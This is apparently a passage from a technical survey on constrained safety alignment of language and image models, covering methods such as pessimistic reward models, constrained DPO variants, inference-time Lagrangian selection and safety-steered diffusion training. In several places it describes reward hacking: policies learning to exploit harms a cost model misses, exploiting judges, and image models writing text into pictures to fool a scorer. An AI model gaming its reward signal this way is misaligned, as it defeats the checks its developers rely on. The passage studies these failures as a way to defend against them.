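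When several cost models score the same response, the cautious choice is to use the highest score. Suppose each of four cost models misses 20% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, using the highest score misses only 0.16% of harmful responses but wrongly flags 3.9% of safe ones. If all four overlook the same types of harm, they still miss 20% of harmful responses, and training can push the policy towards those types.

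Shared errors appear to have limited the ensembles that Dai, Chen and colleagues tested. The four reward models used the same data and the same pretrained model, and differed only in random seed. Worst-case optimisation was more stable than PPO when GPT-4o judged the responses, winning 53.2% of comparisons with the starting model halfway through training and 51.8% at the end. In the tests with a gold model, however, most of the alternatives to the researchers' own method still suffered from overoptimisation, and the uncertainty-weighted version produced responses close to the maximum length. Disagreement among reward models with different training data or architectures might reveal more errors, but these models would add to the memory that constrained training already needs.

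Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) steers the policy away from responses unlike the reward model's training data. The reward model has an additional output that predicts the next token in that data. If this output gives a token a probability below 1 in 10,000, training sets the critic's target after that token to −15, well below the usual values. Other tokens keep their ordinary targets. The critic therefore learns to predict poor results from unfamiliar tokens, which makes the policy avoid them.

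BSPO won 57.5% of comparisons with the starting model, as judged by GPT-4o, halfway through training and 61.5% at the end, so it was still improving when PPO had begun to decline. It also avoided overoptimisation at KL divergences where a KL penalty failed to prevent it. But BSPO assumes that the reward model is accurate on familiar responses, and it may not help with new kinds of prompt, for which no response is familiar. A version of BSPO for cost models would give unfamiliar tokens a high predicted cost. Dai, Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to train with several learned scores.

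Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead change the reward model before training the policy. Many reward models can explain the same human comparisons almost equally well while disagreeing about responses that the comparisons do not cover. Their method, PET, looks for one that gives little credit to its own favourites. In each round, the current reward model picks the best of n sampled responses to a prompt. Training then reduces

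r(favourite) − r(reference response) + w·(error on the human comparisons)

where w sets the importance of fitting the comparisons. Suppose the reward model gives a padded summary 5 and a reference summary 2. If no human comparison supports the high score, training can lower it at little expense. If annotators clearly preferred such summaries, lowering the score would increase the error term, so the model keeps it higher.

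On a standard summarisation dataset, best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues then trained a policy using PPO without a KL penalty, and it performed well even though it moved far from the dataset's usual responses. This suggests that a large KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean poor quality, because the risk depends on whether the reward model is still reliable for the responses the policy produces.

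Their theoretical guarantee compares the method only with policies whose responses the dataset covers, and their experiments did not include a cost limit. A pessimistic cost model would assign a higher cost to the responses the policy tends to produce, unless human labels showed them to be safe. This should make it harder for the policy to exploit harms that the cost model misses, but it could also increase refusals. HC-RLHF adds a margin to the measured cost, which protects against unlucky samples of responses but not against systematic errors in the cost model.

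### Refitting the cost model

The most direct remedy is to label the policy's current responses and retrain the cost model, as Dai and colleagues did in every round of Safe RLHF.

| Test accuracy of the cost model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two responses | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Classifying a response as safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

The cost model's classification accuracy fell by 11 percentage points in round 2, the first round to include red-team prompts. Each round had its own test data, so the later examples may have been harder. The drop still suggests that a cost model's accuracy on ordinary prompts is a poor predictor of its accuracy on attacks.

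Labelling only the responses that the cost model flags can leave the harms it misses undetected. In the example of shifting harm, 1,000 random responses would include 100 harmful ones, 90 of which the cost model misses. If annotators reviewed only the 19 flagged responses, they would find 10 harmful ones and none of the missed type. Random samples and red-team attacks can supply the examples that a cost model lacks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also lists, as a remedy, reweighting existing comparisons to match the policy's current responses. This is cheaper than collecting new labels, but it cannot teach the model about a type of harm that never appears in the old data.

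The Safe RLHF results do not isolate the benefit of refitting. Refitting is also expensive, and each new cost model can have its own weaknesses, which further training may exploit. It works best when engineers repeat it often enough to detect a shift before the policy has moved far.

### Checking responses with several judges

In 2024 a team at Meta proposed constrained generative policy optimisation (CGPO), which adds separate checks to the learned reward. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), CGPO's "mixture of judges" combines fixed rules with language models that evaluate responses. For example, a rule might compare a mathematical answer with the correct result, and a language model might assess whether a response is harmful.

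A response must pass every judge that applies to it. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), the problem for a single task takes the form

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to P(y passes every judge) > 0 and KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ KL_max

As printed, the first condition is very weak, because almost any language model has some chance of producing an acceptable response. To require every response to pass, the condition would have to set that probability to 1. The intended constraint applies to individual responses, so an extremely safe answer cannot make up for a harmful one, whereas a limit on average cost would allow this.

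CGPO works with several update rules, including one that samples a group of responses and trains the policy on the best. A simple way to add the judges is to discard any response that fails their checks before choosing the best. If four responses have rewards of 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the first two fail, the policy learns from the response with reward 3. If all four fail, the prompt provides no acceptable example. GRPO has a similar problem when every response in a group is unsafe.

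*Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports that CGPO improved on standard RLHF by 7.4% on AlpacaEval-2, a test of general chat, and by 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. It also notes that using several reward models and judges requires extra computation. Both benchmarks measure general performance, so these gains do not show how well the judges prevent harm.

Rules are hard to exploit when they check exactly what the designer wants, such as whether a numerical answer is correct. Few kinds of harmful text can be tested this precisely, so safety checks depend mostly on language-model judges, which also make mistakes. Their value depends on whether those mistakes differ from the cost model's. If the cost model misses 90% of harmful responses and an independent judge misses 20%, together they miss 18%. A judge that missed nearly the same responses as the cost model would leave the figure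 close to 90%. The policy can also learn to exploit the judge, even an independent one.

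## Meeting the limit without a reinforcement-learning loop

With the KL penalty, a formula gives the best policy for any given multiplier, so engineers can estimate the right multiplier before they train anything. They can then avoid the usual reinforcement-learning loop by training the policy with supervised learning on pairs of responses, or by leaving the model unchanged and choosing among its outputs.

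### A formula for the best policy

Fix the multiplier λ and consider one prompt x. The policy should maximise the average of r − λc minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy π₀. The best policy is

π_λ(y | x) = π₀(y | x)·exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x)

Z_λ(x) is the average of the exponential factor over the reference policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

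The proof in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* takes the logarithm of the formula and rearranges it. For any policy π, this gives

E_π[r − λc] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) = β·log Z_λ(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_λ)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π_λ is the best choice and its value is β·log Z_λ(x). Averaging this value over prompts and adding λd, where d is the limit, gives the dual function:

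D(λ) = β·E_x[log E_π₀ exp((r − λc)/β)] + λd

For any λ, no policy within the limit can achieve more than D(λ). If some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit, the minimum of D equals the best result achievable within the limit. The slope of D is d minus the average cost of π_λ. Its second derivative is the variance of that policy's cost divided by β, which is never negative, so D is convex. At the minimum of D, the average cost of π_λ equals the limit, unless the limit is already met at λ = 0.

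Suppose the reference policy gives three responses to a prompt equally often, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and costs of 3, −1 and −2. The limit is 0 and β is 1.

| Multiplier | Probability of cost 3 | Of cost −1 | Of cost −2 | Average reward | Average cost | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 1.07 | −0.02 | 1.04 |
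| 1 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 | −1.39 | 1.62 |

The lowest point is at a multiplier of about 0.35. The harmful response still has a probability of 0.31 there, because a limit on average cost lets the two safer responses offset it.

Since the average cost never rises as the multiplier increases, a binary search can find the multiplier that meets the limit. The search starts with the range from 0 to 1. At 0.5, the average cost is −0.56, so the right value must be lower. At 0.25, the cost is 0.43, so the right value must lie between the two. Ten such steps narrow the range to about a thousandth. The search needs no training because it reuses the same responses with different weights.

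With a real model, engineers estimate D from a sample of the reference policy's responses, and the estimate is poor if the best policy is far from the reference. When β is 0.1, a common setting, one extra point of r − λc multiplies a response's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A response that the reference policy gives once in 22,000 attempts can thus become as common as ordinary responses that score one point lower, but a sample of 128 responses would almost certainly miss it.

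### Training on relabelled pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same formula without a cost. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β·log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the Z term cancels for two responses to the same prompt. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(β·log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β·log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

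Minimising this loss is supervised learning. Engineers need a fixed set of comparisons, the policy and a frozen reference model, but no reward model, critic or newly sampled responses.

A cost limit complicates this because the policy should follow a preference based on r − λc, but annotators compare responses only for helpfulness and for harm. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, create the missing labels with a reward model and a cost model. In the earlier two-answer example, r − λc is 2.8 for the full answer and 1.6 for the guarded one when the multiplier λ is 0.4, so the new labels favour the full answer 77% of the time. When λ is 2, they favour it 12% of the time.

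Their method, constrained DPO, trains a policy on the relabelled pairs, measures its average cost, adjusts the multiplier and repeats, with a new DPO run for each multiplier. They tested it on Llama-2-7B with a cost limit of 0, using 2,000 prompts and five responses to each. Learned reward and cost models scored the responses.

| Model | Multiplier | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
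| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 0 | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Constrained DPO | 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| Constrained DPO | 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | Adjusted during training | 0.39 | −11.64 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their method, constrained DPO, earns much more reward than Safe RLHF under the same constraint. Both policies meet the limit, but they are not equally safe. With a multiplier of 0.4, constrained DPO only just meets it, and its costs vary widely (a reported spread of 16.7). If those costs were roughly normally distributed, nearly half of its responses would have a positive cost. With a multiplier of 1, it earned 2.5 points more reward than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was 2.2 points higher. The Safe RLHF policy also started from a different model, Alpaca-7B.

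### Finding the multiplier first

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid repeated training runs. They sample responses from the reference policy, score them, and use the scores to find the multiplier that minimises the dual function. They then train the policy once. They can reuse the scores to find the multiplier for a different limit or KL penalty.

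Their constraint requires the new policy to be safer on average than the reference policy by a set margin. Like RAD, the method therefore works even if the cost model has no meaningful zero.

They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had published. To find the multipliers, they used 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each and tried eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4, where a negative margin allows the policy to become less safe. The trained policies improved by close to the predicted amounts and nearly met their constraints. These measurements used the same cost model as the training, so they show that the calculation works but not that harm fell by the same amount. When GPT-4 compared the responses with those of the starting model, the method was the safest of those tested at any given level of helpfulness, including plain DPO and the first-round Safe RLHF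 model.

The estimated multiplier stabilised with around 600 prompts. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, it was too high, especially for large margins. A small sample probably contains too few of the rare, very safe responses, which makes a strict constraint look harder to meet than it is. The error made the policy more cautious than necessary.

Huang and colleagues also developed PeCAN, a version for teams without reward and cost models. It trains one policy with DPO on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons, then uses β·log(π/π₀) from each as a score. It trains a third policy on the combined scores. PeCAN did slightly worse than the version with separate models, mainly because these scores measured helpfulness and safety inaccurately.

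### Training for helpfulness, then for safety

Stepwise alignment, or SACPO, which Wachi and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids both relabelling and separate scoring models. It relies on the fact that the factor in the formula splits into two parts:

exp((r − λc)/β) = exp(r/β)·exp(−λc/β)

Engineers can therefore run DPO on helpfulness comparisons to get a policy π_r, then run it again on safety comparisons with π_r as the reference model and β/λ as the KL penalty strength. In the three-response example, helpfulness training gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Safety training with the multiplier λ set to 0.35 then scales these by factors of 0.35, 1.42 and 2.01. The rescaled probabilities are 0.31, 0.46 and 0.24, the same as in the table.

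The weakness of SACPO, according to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, is that engineers must already know the right multiplier. The paper's own method, primal-dual DPO, also starts by training a policy on helpfulness. It then derives a loss for the safety comparisons that contains both π_r and the original reference model. However, the original model's probabilities cancel, leaving

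−log σ((β/λ)·[log(π(safer)/π_r(safer)) − log(π(more harmful)/π_r(more harmful))])

This is the same loss as in SACPO's safety step. With β at 0.1 and a multiplier of 4, primal-dual DPO has the same β/λ (0.025) as the SACPO model in the paper's experiments. Its reported advantage over SACPO must therefore come from other differences, such as the learning rate, which was 50% higher.

Primal-dual DPO adds a way to adjust the multiplier. After each training run, several people judge whether each response in a new sample is safe. If three out of ten call a response unsafe, its estimated cost is log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. As printed, the formula gives minus infinity when everyone calls a response safe, so in practice it needs a bound.

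The experiments replaced these human judgements with either a fixed multiplier of 1, 2, 3 or 4 or an adaptive one. The adaptive version started from the policy trained with a multiplier of 2 and used a published cost model to adjust the multiplier over 20 further training steps, which took less than an hour. On the test prompts from the Safe RLHF project, fixed multipliers of 2 to 4 beat almost every other method that trains on fixed comparisons, but not the final Safe RLHF model. Primal-dual DPO did better than that model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

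The results for the adaptive version are inconsistent. The paper describes it as much better than the fixed versions, but one table gives it an average reward of −10.0 and an average cost of 3.0 at the chosen limit of 1.495. Another table, which lists the same test set and scoring models, gives the policy with a fixed multiplier of 3 a reward of 0.1 and a cost of −10.6. In the first table, loosening the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 raises the reward by 5.7 points, so the method may be extremely sensitive to the limit, or the table may contain an error.

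In another experiment, cutting the number of helpfulness comparisons from about 27,000 to about 270 lowered the final reward only from 0.14 to −0.69, while the average cost fell from −10.6 to −12.1. This suggests that a small set of helpfulness judgements can be enough if the safety data are plentiful.

### Changing the order of unsafe pairs

SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains only one network. It starts with helpfulness comparisons in which each response also has a safe or unsafe label. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the method reverses the preference so that the policy learns to prefer the safe one. It then trains the policy on the edited pairs with ordinary DPO.

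SafeDPO has no multiplier to adjust and no numerical limit on average cost. Swapping, like a limit on the rate of harm, does not account for severity. SafeDPO scored lower than primal-dual DPO in the primal-dual DPO paper's experiments. Those experiments left out a supervised fine-tuning step from the original SafeDPO procedure so that every method started from the same model. This omission may have put SafeDPO at a disadvantage.

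### When the network cannot represent the best policy

The formula for the best policy assumes that the policy can give any probability to any response, which a neural network may not be able to do. In the three-response example, suppose that a network has to give the responses with costs of 3 and −1 equal probability because it cannot tell them apart. With the calculated multiplier of 0.35, the best policy it can represent gives each of them a probability of 0.38. Its average cost is then 0.28, above the limit of 0. A multiplier of 0.5 would bring the average cost back to 0, but we could not calculate that value from the reference policy's responses alone.

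*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) remedies this by alternating between training the policy for the current multiplier and correcting the multiplier. In the example, the measured cost of 0.28 would make the multiplier rise until it reached 0.5. Alternating brings back the repeated training that one-shot dualisation avoids. The method trains the policy to maximise the Lagrangian before each change to the multiplier, whereas a joint update changes the multiplier after every small policy step.

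To analyse how much the network's limitations matter, Zhang and colleagues also bound the gap between the best result for an unrestricted policy and the lowest value of the dual function for a network. They bound how far the trained policy can fall short in reward and in meeting its constraints when the multiplier is close to its best value. They conclude that such methods can find the best constrained policy, apart from an error due to the network. They tested the method on Safe RLHF's preference data and on HH-RLHF, a set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic.

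### What each method needs and guarantees

The methods differ in which networks they train, what judgements they need and how they set the multiplier. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* classifies the guarantees below as applying to the policy that training produces.

| Method | Networks trained | Human judgements | Multiplier | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained DPO | Reward model, cost model, a policy for each multiplier | Helpfulness and safety comparisons, safety labels | Adjusted after each run | None |
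| One-shot dualisation | Reward model, cost model, policy | Helpfulness and safety comparisons | Calculated before training | Close to the best policy if the scores are accurate |
| PeCAN | Three policies | Helpfulness and safety comparisons | Calculated before the final policy | As above, if the two scoring policies are accurate |
| SACPO | Two policies | Helpfulness and safety comparisons | Chosen in advance | Weakens as the chosen multiplier moves away from the right one |
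| SafeDPO | One policy | Helpfulness comparisons, safety labels | None | None |
| Primal-dual DPO | Two policies | Helpfulness and safety comparisons, labels on new responses | Adjusted in theory, fixed in most tests | Holds for a random choice among the policies from all rounds |
| Iterative dual method | Reward model, cost model, repeatedly updated policy | Helpfulness and safety comparisons | Adjusted after each policy update | Close to the best policy, apart from the network's limitations |

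The guarantees are weaker in practice than they look. The theorem for one-shot dualisation assumes that the truly best policy also meets the constraint according to the learned cost model, and engineers cannot check this assumption. The error bound for primal-dual DPO grows with the number of possible prompts and responses, which is so large for a language model that the bound is useless.

Primal-dual DPO's error also depends on how well the comparisons cover the policy's responses. A second version removes this dependence by collecting new comparisons and adding a bonus for unfamiliar responses. Its error bound still grows with the number of possible responses, and the paper's experiments do not include this version.

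### Leaving the model frozen

Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA), the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, doesn't train the policy. It calculates the multiplier λ from the reference policy's responses and uses r − λc to choose the model's output. The simplest version is best-of-n sampling, which generates 20 responses to each prompt and selects the one with the highest r − λc. Engineers can change the limit by recalculating λ, but they still need a reward model and a cost model.

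The researchers calculated the multiplier from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of these data, which took about two minutes, and used a value near the top of the resulting range as a precaution. The table shows how the limit affected Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion parameters.

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Measured average cost |
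|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The average cost met every limit that had a solution, but the method could change the cost only within a narrow range. Choosing by reward alone already gave an average cost of −3.50, and even a multiplier of 17 lowered it by only about one more point. Because the model is frozen, selection can't lower the cost below that of the lowest-cost response among its 20 attempts.

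The paper describes its multiplier as exact for methods that choose among complete responses. This is true if the system picks each response with a probability proportional to exp((r − λc)/β), given enough samples. The multiplier is not exact if the system always picks the response with the highest score. In the three-response example with a multiplier of 0.35, the response with reward 1 and cost −1 has the highest score and appears at least once in 20 samples 99.97% of the time. The average cost is therefore about −1 rather than the intended 0.

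The theorem's bound on sampling error is also too loose to offer much reassurance. Even if rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the multiplier is at most 1, the bound falls to 0.1 only with about 240 million sampled responses per prompt. The actual error may be much smaller, and the measured costs in the table suggest it was.

LARA can also guide a model token by token, by adding the score of the partial response to the log-probability of each candidate token. This avoids generating 20 complete responses, but the multiplier is only approximate, because the exact probability of the next token depends on every possible continuation. Two of the three token-level methods tested, ARGS and PARGS, gave unhelpful responses. CD-Q did best, probably because it predicts the final score of a partial response, whereas ARGS scores unfinished responses with a model trained on complete ones.

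On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-20 sampling with the calculated multiplier was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, according to reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini also rated Safe RLHF best, but its scores for best-of-20 sampling hardly changed with the multiplier.

The researchers attribute this to the judge. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models, so it may have rated general quality in both cases. A higher multiplier may instead have mostly selected responses that the cost models scored well for reasons unrelated to harm. Human ratings could distinguish between the two explanations.

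### When online training is worth its price

Training on fixed pairs needs much less hardware than Safe RLHF. For a seven-billion-parameter model, DPO keeps one trained network and one frozen network in memory, which together take about 126 gigabytes, compared with 380 for Safe RLHF's six networks by the same count. Most of the primal-dual DPO experiments ran on a single accelerator, while Dai and colleagues used eight. Keeping the multiplier fixed during training also prevents it from oscillating.

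The main drawback is that the policy never learns from its own mistakes. DPO compares only the two responses in each pair and does not directly constrain the probabilities of other responses. Suppose the safer response falls from a probability of 0.2 to 0.1 and the harmful one from 0.2 to 0.01. The loss improves because the safer response is now ten times as likely as the harmful one, but 0.29 of the probability has moved to responses that nobody compared, some of which may be harmful. An online method could sample those responses and score them with the cost model.

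Online training can also find good responses that are initially too rare to appear in a fixed sample. Reinforcement learning can reach them gradually by making partly better answers more common and then sampling from the improved policy.

Both approaches are vulnerable to errors in the costs. One-shot dualisation and LARA use a learned cost model, while SACPO and SafeDPO depend directly on noisy human labels. Training on fixed pairs gives a policy less opportunity to find responses that a cost model misjudges, but best-of-20 sampling can pick them out because it selects whichever response scores best.

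The comparison with LARA is the clearest evidence for online training, because Safe RLHF and LARA started from the same three-billion-parameter models and aimed for the same cost limits. Safe RLHF needed four accelerators, compared with two for SafeDPO. The final Safe RLHF model also benefited from three rounds of new judgements and red-team prompts, so its lead over primal-dual DPO is harder to interpret.

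Online training is most likely to be worthwhile for a widely used model that faces deliberate attacks, provided that people label its new responses and refit the cost model as the policy changes. A frozen model with LARA makes more sense when limits change often and traffic is light, because writing 20 responses of 300 tokens requires 6,000 generated tokens per answer. For a stable task with good labels and a starting model that already gives acceptable answers fairly often, training on fixed pairs is the sensible first choice. Engineers can then red-team the trained policy, label the failures and run DPO again to cover new failures without a full reinforcement-learning loop.

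## Applying the constraint to image diffusion models

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, engineers add random noise to real images in many small steps, and a neural network learns to undo each step. To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it a little at a time, guided by a text prompt. At each step the network predicts the average of the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds a small amount of fresh noise:

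zₜ₋₁ = μ(zₜ, x, t) + σₜ·ε

Here zₜ is the image with t steps to go, x is the prompt, μ is the network's prediction, σₜ is the noise level and ε is a set of standard normal random numbers.

### Denoising as an episode

PPO and similar updates need the probability of what the policy produced. For a finished image, this probability is impractical to compute because countless noisy paths lead to the same image. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by treating each denoising step as an action, a method they call denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO).

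| Part of the decision problem | In DDPO |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt, the step number and the current noisy image |
| Action | The next, less noisy image |
| Transition | The action becomes the current image, and the step number falls by one |
| Reward | Zero until the last step, then a score for the finished image |

The sampler draws each action from a normal distribution, so its log-probability has an exact formula:

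log π(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, x) = −‖zₜ₋₁ − μ‖²/(2σₜ²) + constant

Suppose the network predicts 0.50 for one number in the image and the sampler draws 0.55. The update moves the prediction towards 0.55 if the finished image scores above average, and away from it if the image scores below average. DDPO does this for every number at all 50 steps, using the same final score each time. *VGGRPO* (2026), a paper on video generation, points out that the score can come from any black box because training never differentiates it. A human label or a safety classifier would therefore work as a cost. The formula is undefined when σₜ is zero, so sampling must include some randomness.

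Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with 256 new images per round and a clip range of 0.0001, a thousandth of Safe RLHF's. On three rewards, DDPO outperformed reward-weighted regression, which treats the whole image as one action and retrains the model mostly on its best outputs. Later methods such as Flow-GRPO combine DDPO's formulation with GRPO. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) reports that Flow-GRPO raised a newer Stable Diffusion model's score from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, colours and positions.

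Models trained with DDPO also exploited faulty scores. When a vision-language model scored whether pictures showed the right number of animals, the policy learned to write something like the number into the picture. One image of eight turtles contained the text "sixx ttutttas". An image generator trained against a vision-language safety judge could learn similar tricks. Black and colleagues handled overoptimisation by manually selecting the last good checkpoint.

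### Why a finite-horizon method fits

e-COP, the finite-horizon update rule from robot control, matches this set-up better than it matches text. The number of steps is fixed in advance, whereas a language model decides when to stop writing. e-COP's theory also calls for a policy that depends on the time step, and a diffusion network already receives the step number as an input. DDPO doesn't discount the final reward either, so e-COP's identity for finite episodes applies directly.

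The backward loop still takes a lot of compute. Each denoising step needs its own pass through the network, so ordinary DDPO makes 50 training passes per image, while e-COP's loop would make 1,275. The loop would also give the last steps the most weight, although the early steps largely determine what the picture shows. For images, as for text, the damped multiplier is the more useful part of e-COP.

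An engineer could add the constraint to DDPO by replacing the final reward r with r − wC, where C is the finished image's cost and w is the damped weight on cost. DDPO standardises the scores for each prompt, so the engineer would need to standardise reward and cost separately, as in Constrained GRPO. Rare unsafe images would also make the multiplier noisy, as rare violations do for text.

### Judging an unfinished picture

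A cost on the finished image, like a cost on the last token of a response, doesn't show which step caused the harm. A cost critic would have to predict harm from an image that is mostly noise. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) note in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* that scoring the noisiest images is exceptionally hard even for an experienced person.

Safety classifiers trained only on clean images have the same problem. Engineers can retrain them on noisy images, or use the diffusion model to predict the finished image at each step and have the classifier score that prediction. The second approach, universal guidance, steers the diffusion model without retraining it. Black and colleagues tested it with a predictor of aesthetic ratings on the prompt "wolf". Universal guidance raised the average score from 5.95 to 6.14, compared with 6.63 for DDPO,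 and took almost two minutes per image instead of four seconds.

Memory is another obstacle. Yang and colleagues estimate that each step takes about 6 gigabytes even when training changes only a small set of added parameters, so applying DPO to a whole episode of 20 to 50 steps would need more than 100 gigabytes. Because of memory limits, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of DDPO that tracks gradients for at most two steps.

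These limits depend partly on the implementation. DDPO's gradient is a sum over steps, so a program can compute one term, add it to a running total and free the memory. The gradient of a whole-episode DPO loss is a single number times such a sum. Engineers could calculate that number first, then process the steps one at a time, but this would require running the network twice. Methods that differentiate the finished image's score back through every step have to store the whole chain or recompute it.

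### Learning from people's choices

Yang and colleagues instead apply DPO separately to each step, in a method called D3PO. They generate two images from the same noise, ask a person which finished image is better, and assume that every step towards the preferred image was better than the corresponding step towards the other. This avoids both a reward model and the memory problem, but it credits steps that did not affect the person's choice.

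In one experiment on safety, they used prompts such as "provocative art", which could lead to either acceptable or explicit pictures, and generated 1,000 images in each of ten rounds. They had one person label the images and another check the labels, reasoning that people differ little about image safety. People may agree about nudity, but annotators often disagreed about harm in Safe RLHF and in Safe RLHF-V, which trains models that take images as input rather than generate them.

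The share of safe images rose during training, and Yang and colleagues write that the final model consistently produced safe ones. They show this result only as a curve and do not report how well the safer images matched their prompts. Each round's model became the reference for the next, as in Safe RLHF. D3PO showed early on that safety labels alone can change an image model, but it sets no limit on harm and offers no way to choose how much quality to give up.

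### When the prompt asks for harm

Most image rewards measure how well a picture matches its prompt. If the prompt asks for something unsafe, a higher reward means a more harmful picture. A large enough multiplier on the cost would outweigh this reward, but the reward and the cost would still conflict on every unsafe prompt. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria et al., 2026) changes the reward itself instead of using a multiplier.

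Their method relies on a CLIP-style model, which represents texts and images as directions in a shared space, so that a picture and its caption point roughly the same way. They average the directions of some safe descriptions, subtract the average for unsafe ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a safety direction, v. A prompt counts as unsafe if its own direction, p, points away from v, meaning that p·v is negative. Training then compares the image with p + 0.5v, scaled back to length 1, instead of with p. (The formula steers only unsafe prompts, while the printed algorithm steers all of them.)

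In an invented two-dimensional case, v is (0, 1) and an unsafe prompt is (0.8, −0.6). The steered prompt is about (0.99, −0.12).

| Image | Direction | Reward with original prompt | Reward with steered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows exactly what the prompt asks for | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Same subject, neutral treatment | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Very safe, less related | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.28 | 0.72 |

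Steering makes the neutral picture the best of the three. The target still lies slightly on the unsafe side, as it does for any prompt with p·v below −0.5. An unsafe prompt that the model places on the safe side gets no steering, so training rewards images that follow it.

Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion with GRPO on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 harmless prompts about objects, colours and positions. They tested it on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. They used one classifier to count exposed body parts and another to detect seven kinds of inappropriate content, including violence and self-harm.

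| Model | Body parts detected | Of which breasts, genitals or buttocks | Inappropriate images | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 304 | 48.9% | 42.1% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 31 | 4 | 18.1% | 47.8% |
| Variant with unsafe descriptions only | 15 | 3 | 33.4% | – |

The abstract combines results from two versions of the model as if one had achieved both. The main model produced 18.07% inappropriate images, and a variant had 15 nudity detections. The main model is better, because the variant produced almost twice as many inappropriate images and the main model's 16 extra detections are nearly all feet, bellies and armpits. The fall in inappropriate images from 48.9% to 18.1% is also encouraging because the unsafe training prompts covered only nudity. The comparison with Safe-DPO, a competing preference-based method, is less reliable. Safe-DPO's listed overall rate of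 19.8% is lower than its rate in any of the five reported categories, so the overall figure could be right only if the rates in the two missing categories were much lower.

The effect on image quality is mixed. The GenEval score rose by 5.8 percentage points, but the harmless training prompts resembled GenEval's own, and training on the nudity prompts alone raised the score by 2.0 points. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real photographs, worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on synthetic images and treat the distance as a sign that the distribution of images has shifted, not as a direct measure of visual quality. UCE, a method that edits a model's weights directly, kept the distance at 37.4, but its images still had 182 nudity detections.

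Giving the model a safe target can work better than a plain penalty. Training it only to avoid matching unsafe prompts lowered its average unsafe score from 0.99 to 0.018, but worsened the distance from 91 to 167. The steered reward, which uses a safe target, lowered the unsafe score to 0.002 and worsened the distance only to 99. In constrained training, if the multiplier kept rising, the objective would approach the plain penalty because the reward would have little weight.

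The improvement also held when Kumar and colleagues changed the sampler after training. With nine samplers, some of them deterministic, unsafe scores were close to zero by the end. This matters because people who download an open model choose their own sampler.

SafeDiffusion-R1 still has no limit on harm. Its steering strength of 0.5 works like a fixed weight and has to be tuned by the same trial and error. One could also keep the steered reward and add a classifier's cost, weighted by a multiplier that adjusts during training.

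### Limits on a distribution, an average and each image

A constraint on an image model can apply at three levels.

| What the constraint applies to | Requirement | Can safe images offset an unsafe one? |
|---|---|---|
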